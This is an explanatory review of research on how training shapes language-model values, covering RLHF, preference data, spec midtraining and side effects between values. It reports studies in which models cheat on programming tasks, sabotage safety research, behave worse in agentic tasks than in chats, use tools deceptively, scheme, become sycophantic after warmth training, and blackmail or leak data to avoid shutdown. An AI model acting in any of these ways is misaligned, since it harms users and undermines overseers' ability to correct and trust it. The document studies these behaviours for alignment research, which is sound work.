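The study also can't show that the traits are broadly shared, because training can make a value generalise whether or not most people hold it. The researchers drew the traits from concerns in writing about AI alignment. One trait involves resisting decisions based on prestige or dominance, and people who value deference to elders or experts might reject it. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that deciding which values AI should have requires wider public discussion.

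### When the model acts instead of talking

A judge can read a model's whole response in a chat, but a person may see only the final report of an agentic task, in which the model takes many steps by itself using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A model that writes good advice about honesty in a chat could still conceal a failed step in an agentic task.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found this kind of split in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The experiment had three main stages:

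1. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks.
2. They trained it with RL on tasks where cheating would earn a reward. It learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.
3. They applied RLHF safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model then behaved well in tests that looked like chats, but its misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

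A developer who tested only the chats would have concluded that the safety training had worked. The researchers found three remedies that did help: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour.

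OpenAI's trait study found more hopeful but still mixed results for behaviour with tools. Its trait conversations were not designed to teach honest tool use, yet in a test of deceptive tool use, misbehaviour fell from 91.3% of cases for the standard model to 67.8% for the trained model. In a test for scheming, the rate fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. These tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use, but the results show that transfer from conversation to action was far from complete.

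The results for cheating on impossible programming tasks were inconsistent. The trait-trained model scored much better in one analysis, but in a study of monitoring, the rates of misbehaviour on such tasks were almost the same, at 49.7% and 47.3%. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not explain why the two results differ.

The two studies are compatible because OpenAI added good examples to an otherwise normal training run, while Anthropic tried to repair a model that had already learned to cheat. Chat-like training may be enough to improve how a model behaves when using tools, but not enough to undo habits it learned while using them.

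### Behaviour under pressure

Some people will try to make a model behave badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions before the questions in five health and mental-health tests. The average scores, where higher is better, were:

| Added instruction | Standard model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
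| Give prohibited mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

When told to give poor medical guidance, the standard model lost nearly two thirds of its score and the trait-trained model lost about a quarter. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to be careful, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

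Retraining is a stronger form of pressure, and it matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model and a comparison model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by doctors, fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. But on a set of general alignment questions, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the comparison model.

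The comparison model in this experiment had not gone through RL, whereas the standard model in the other experiments had received as much RL as the trait-trained one. Ordinary RL might therefore have provided some or all of the protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for stronger attacks and longer fine-tuning runs.

Resistance to change is also a drawback when people want to keep correcting a model, because later human judgements may have less effect on a mistaken value that training has made hard to remove. The researchers warn against "lock-in" of undesirable traits for this reason. Also training the model to be open to correction may help, but they did not test whether the model, though hard to retrain for bad purposes, was easy to retrain for good ones.

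### Does continuing human judgement help?

None of the results above isolates the effect of repeatedly asking people for judgements during training. To isolate it, researchers would train two copies of the same starting model with the same number of human labels. People would judge only the starting model's responses for the first copy, but would judge the second copy's own responses as it changed. Researchers would then test both copies in situations that neither set of judgements covered. No published experiment appears to do all of this.

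Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, came closest. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using either labels gathered in advance or labels that kept arriving during training. In the second case, they retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels came in. The numbers of labels were equal in each comparison:

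| Task | Labels for each model | How often people preferred the model with continuing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news | 60,000 | 65% |

Continuing judgement made little or no difference on the simple style tasks but seemed to help with summaries. This makes sense if the reward model needs fresh labels mainly when training changes the policy's responses a lot. But the evidence is noisy. On the Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with 60,000 continuing labels to one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, so chance differences between training runs may be large enough to explain much of the advantage in the table.

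The test texts were also new examples of the kinds used in training, so the experiment tested at most whether trained behaviour holds for new prompts, the easiest kind of new situation. It did not involve moral questions or conflicts between values.

Bai and colleagues' test of mixing fresh comparisons with older ones is also inconclusive. The mixture included selected responses and came with different training prompts, and crowdworkers assessed only helpfulness, which both models had trained on. Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment and Google DeepMind's study of efficient exploration controlled the comparison more tightly, but in both, a program or another model supplied the judgements.

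Collecting human judgements throughout training can also reinforce a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and these made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and labellers preferred them to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspected that labellers were looking for copied text to check accuracy quickly. They also found labellers' work harder to monitor when labels had to arrive continuously, and recommended collecting labels in batches.

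Stiennon and colleagues took that advice the following year. They alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, and gave labellers regular feedback. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Their models are the ones that transferred from Reddit to news, but the team changed too many things at once to show that the batches were responsible.

Continuing human judgement may also not be enough for a more basic reason. In most of these experiments, the model's responses change during training, but the prompts keep coming from the same collection. People see how the model's advice to nervous speakers develops, but never see what it does when someone gives it access to their email. Their new judgements can correct new behaviour in familiar situations, but can cover unfamiliar situations only if someone also changes what the model is asked to do.

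## What decides which values a model learns

If developers change the requests as well as collecting fresh judgements, people can judge a model in new situations. The judgements may still leave open which value the model learns, because most sets of judgements fit more than one. Suppose a model helps people prepare presentations, and judges make these choices:

| Situation | Reply the judges chose | How honesty explains it | How avoiding blame explains it |
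|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker wants a statistic that the model is unsure of | Gives the figure and warns that it may be out of date | The figure is uncertain | Nobody can complain later if it is wrong |
| The speaker asks whether the slides are ready | Points out that two slides contradict each other | They do contradict each other | The speaker can't say that nobody warned them |
| The speaker finds an error the model made | Admits the error | The model did make it | Denying an obvious error would make things worse |

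Now suppose the model has put a wrong sales figure on a slide and notices the error before the speaker does. A model that had learned honesty would point it out, while one that had learned to avoid blame would keep quiet, because nobody is likely to find out. We can't predict which will happen from the three choices in the table, and a thousand more like them would not help.

The Bradley-Terry loss is also the same for a reward for honesty and a reward for avoiding blame if the two give the same score differences on every judged pair. Only a judgement about a case like the unnoticed error can separate them. Without such a judgement, which value the model learns depends on other things, such as what it learned before anyone judged it.

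### Values that come before the judgements

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 leading open-weight reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama leaned towards words associated with agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words associated with communion (roughly, closeness to other people). The underlying Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way, so the difference began in pretraining.

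SFT adds its own leanings. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. An AI judge estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers treated the averages as the model's value on that topic.

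These averages changed early in SFT, and the direction depended on the data. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, almost entirely in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely raised that of a neutral one. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so they could unintentionally give a model opinions on immigration.

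Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets with PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is an RL algorithm often used in RLHF. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and mostly stops learning from a pair once the chosen response leads by a set margin. The models largely kept the stances they had acquired in SFT. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, which fits most but not all of their figures. On climate change, for example, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

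### Testing why preferences changed so little

Preference training may be bad at changing values, or the preference pairs may have contained little information about values. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, tone or length.

To separate these explanations, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of response pairs with a wide gap in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, an AI model wrote one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. One version of the dataset always labeled the supporting response as preferred, and a second version used the same pairs with the labels swapped. If preference training couldn't change values, both versions should have left the trained model's stances unchanged.

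DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when supporting responses were labelled as preferred. When opposing responses were preferred, the model moved only partway towards opposition, probably because it had rarely given opposing responses before. SimPO raised support by only 0.15 when supporting responses were preferred. PPO left support almost unchanged with either set of labels.

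So preference training can change a model's stances when the pairs differ enough, but the effect also depends on the algorithm and, for PPO, on its settings. PPO's KL penalty kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model, and the model's stances changed more when the researchers reduced the penalty.

This matters for anyone collecting human judgements. Ten thousand careful choices between two polite, neutral answers will teach a model very little about immigration.

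But the *Value Drifts* measure has the same ambiguity as the judges' choices about presentations, because it records which side a model takes but not why. A model that supports immigration for the sake of economic growth gets the same score as one that supports it out of compassion, even though the two might disagree about refugees who cannot work.

Preference training also seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers published its data and a copy of the model from each training stage. The study gave the model about 44,000 questions, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values, and ranked the values by how often the model chose them. Safety-related values rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO. The ranking changed little in the final RL stage,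 which rewarded only answers that a program could check.

Some of these changes in values may be a single change. For several values, the test's highest-scoring answers were refusals, so a model that refused more requests would appear to gain all of those values. When Sun and colleagues wrote a new version of the test without refusals, the values that had been linked to refusing still tended to rise and fall together, though less strongly, which suggests that they share some general tendency towards caution.

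### Giving the model the reasons

If the examples fit several values, developers can try to tell the model which one they mean. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this between pretraining and fine-tuning, with documents about a written spec for the model's behaviour. Their simplest experiment used cheese:

1. They wrote two specs that endorsed the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained them as a liking for affordable things, and the other as a liking for American things.
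2. They generated documents discussing each spec, and trained one copy of a pretrained Llama model on each set of documents.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.
4. They tested the copies on subjects that the chats had not covered.

The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning was identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed weaker effects, so the chats also contributed. The documents seem to have taught the model the value directly and also influenced what it learned from the chats.

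Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The new spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgement. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary chats in which the assistant behaved well.

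Training on both the documents and the chats cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning without the documents left the rates at 48% and 14%, even when the examples included the assistant's reasoning. Training on the documents alone also fell well short of the combined result.

The documents helped most when examples were scarce. When the examples didn't include reasoning, adding the documents gave similar results with 40 to 60 times fewer examples. With very large numbers of examples that did include reasoning, one model showed almost no harmful behaviour even without the documents. If the same holds for human judgements, a developer who can collect only a few should put more effort into explaining them.

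Explaining the rules in the spec also helped. Models trained on five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and to 2% when they instead added an equally long explanation of the values behind the original five. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour overall, so these results are not a reason to abandon rules.

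### Good behaviour with and without reasons

An earlier study found that Claude and other models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). On three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

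The team also tried choosing the examples with the reward model Anthropic was using for RLHF, but this worked even worse than keeping every example in which the AI resisted. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model did not measure good behaviour well in these situations. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools, so a reward model suited to chats may have had little basis for scoring an AI's actions.

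In the most efficient examples, which looked quite different from the tests, Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens of these examples worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted temptation and explained its ethics. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to pass the original tests.

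The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and the rate of misbehaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. The constitution therefore strongly influenced the result, even though AI models wrote the examples.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further runs, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later RL for harmlessness. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. They also found that a model reported Claude's beliefs differently from its own, so it may have learned facts about a character without fully adopting that character's values.

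### Where the documents failed

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. The company took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and made three copies. It trained one on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behaved well and another on the same number in which the AIs behaved badly. The third skipped this stage. It then trained all three with SFT and RL on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

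The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AIs in similar situations | The copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst |
| Chats | Both copies trained on documents did as well as the third or better, with little consistent difference between them |
| Tasks with tools | No significant difference between the three, on average |

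On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on good behaviour. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that training on any text about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent and so make good behaviour easier to learn later.

The conflict with the other two studies may come from differences in the documents and in the training that followed. Li and colleagues used documents that explained a spec, then fine-tuned the model on examples of the intended behaviour. OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs, and the later training included nothing designed to show the model how to behave. If documents mainly help a model interpret later examples, they should have little effect without those examples.

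This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic reduced misbehaviour by training a model on stories and then only on generic chat examples. But those chats came from Anthropic's normal training mix, and the main story experiment did not include long reasoning RL. A direct test would train models on each kind of document, then give them the same later training, with and without examples of good behaviour.

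### When training one value changes another

Training can also change values that nobody meant to teach. To measure this, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They used four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 49 values, they trained one copy of each model with SFT and another with DPO, then tested every copy on all 66.

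The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. An AI judge scored how well the model's action fitted each value, from 0 to 1. If a is a model's average score on some value before training and a′ is its average afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose training a model to give honest feedback raises its score for avoiding a preachy tone from 0.6 to 0.8. The score could have risen by at most 0.4, so the effect is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the score had fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect would be −0.5, because the model would have lost half its original score. Dividing gains by the largest possible gain and losses by the original score keeps the effect between −1 and 1. If losses were also divided by the largest possible gain, a fall from 0.95 to 0.5 would give −9, and a few such cases would dominate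 the averages.

The side effects were substantial. In one Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect on the intended value was 0.33, and the average effect on other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18. The worst was −0.79, meaning that training on one value removed nearly four fifths of the model's score on another. The test makes some losses unavoidable because each scenario forces a choice between two values. But each value was paired with dozens of others, so only a small share of its scenarios set it against the trained value.

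The pattern of side effects was stable across models. Liu and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The correlation was around 0.9 between two different models trained in the same way, but only 0.60 to 0.69 between DPO and SFT on the same model. How developers teach a value therefore seems to matter more than which of these models they teach it to. However, the two methods also used different data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the algorithm or the examples caused the difference.

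### Predicting the side effects

Comparing the descriptions of two values is almost useless for predicting whether training on one will affect the other. Liu and colleagues used software to measure how similar the descriptions were in meaning, and found a correlation of 0.05 between that similarity and the actual effects.

They did much better using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each value, they had the model write some responses that followed it and some that violated it, then took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of response. The similarity between two values' differences had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects. Any method that assumes value A affects value B as much as B affects A could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89.

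A correlation of 0.45 is high enough to suggest which side effects to look for first, but it leaves about four fifths of the variation in ranks unexplained. Sun and colleagues also had mixed results. An earlier paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, reported a correlation of 0.74 when they used activations to predict how DPO would change Olmo's values, but after trying several methods on more models, they described their results as somewhat inconclusive.

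The activations also helped predict whether a model would recover after a reply that violated its values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on six values each, then inserted such a reply into the conversation as if the model had written it. Models whose six values had similar activations were more likely to return to good behaviour, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions of the values didn't significantly predict this.

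Other work confirms that teaching a value can have effects its name doesn't suggest. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) sorted existing preference pairs by the values in their responses and trained eight open-weight models on 15 values, one at a time. They also told the trained models to express the value. Unsurprisingly, models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity also expressed innovation. But training for creativity also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, more so than training for deception or violence did. On average, training for each of the 15 values made models more validating towards users.

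The labels for some values were unreliable. People who checked the examples meant to show empathy saw it in only 38% of them, perhaps because they expect some empathy from every assistant. Some of the effects may also have come from the instruction to express each value rather than from the preference pairs.

### The cost of warmth

The best evidence of a harmful side effect comes from training for empathy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had an AI model rewrite responses from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewrites and compared the models before and after on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

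Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. For example, a model trained for warmth might agree with a sad user that the Earth is flat, while the original model would gently correct them.

Extra training alone probably did not cause this. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold rewrites of the same responses, the resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

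Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause is human writing, where people who want to seem warm often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. A model that has learned to associate warmth with agreement could become more agreeable when developers ask only for warmth. The association isn't necessarily harmful. OpenAI's trait study found mostly beneficial transfer, but its training rewarded truthfulness along with the other traits, while training on the warm rewrites didn't reward the model for contradicting a user who was wrong.

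### What to check after each round

Suppose a team uses a round of judging to make a model kinder to panicking speakers. If people then prefer its replies to those speakers, the round has worked as intended, but the model may have changed in other ways. The team should also check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, reports errors the speaker has not noticed, and corrects speakers who are wrong, especially those who sound upset. The studies above give reasons to think that training for kindness could affect these other behaviors.

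Comparing the old and new models by hand on 66 values, with 20 pairs of replies for each, would require 1,320 comparisons. At 419 seconds each, the average in CH-Wang and colleagues' study of long responses, this would take more than 150 hours after every round. AI judges could do a first pass, and people could concentrate on values whose scores had changed or whose activations resembled those of the trained value. Because these signals are weak predictors, people should also check some values at random.

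Before a round of feedback, developers can check whether the two replies in each pair differ on the value they want to teach, since judges can't express a preference between honesty and tact if both replies are equally honest. They can also add pairs in which the likely explanations for judges' choices favor different replies, such as a pair where one reply reports an unnoticed error and the other hides it. The examples for supervised fine-tuning need the same scrutiny, because they may set a model's values before judges compare any replies.

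Adding every failed check to the next round's training data is risky, because the model may learn to pass those checks without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic found that training on scenarios much like its blackmail test reduced blackmail but not misbehaviour on a broader set of tests that the training had not imitated. If the unnoticed error on the slide becomes a training example, the team will need a different way to find out whether the model has learned to be honest.
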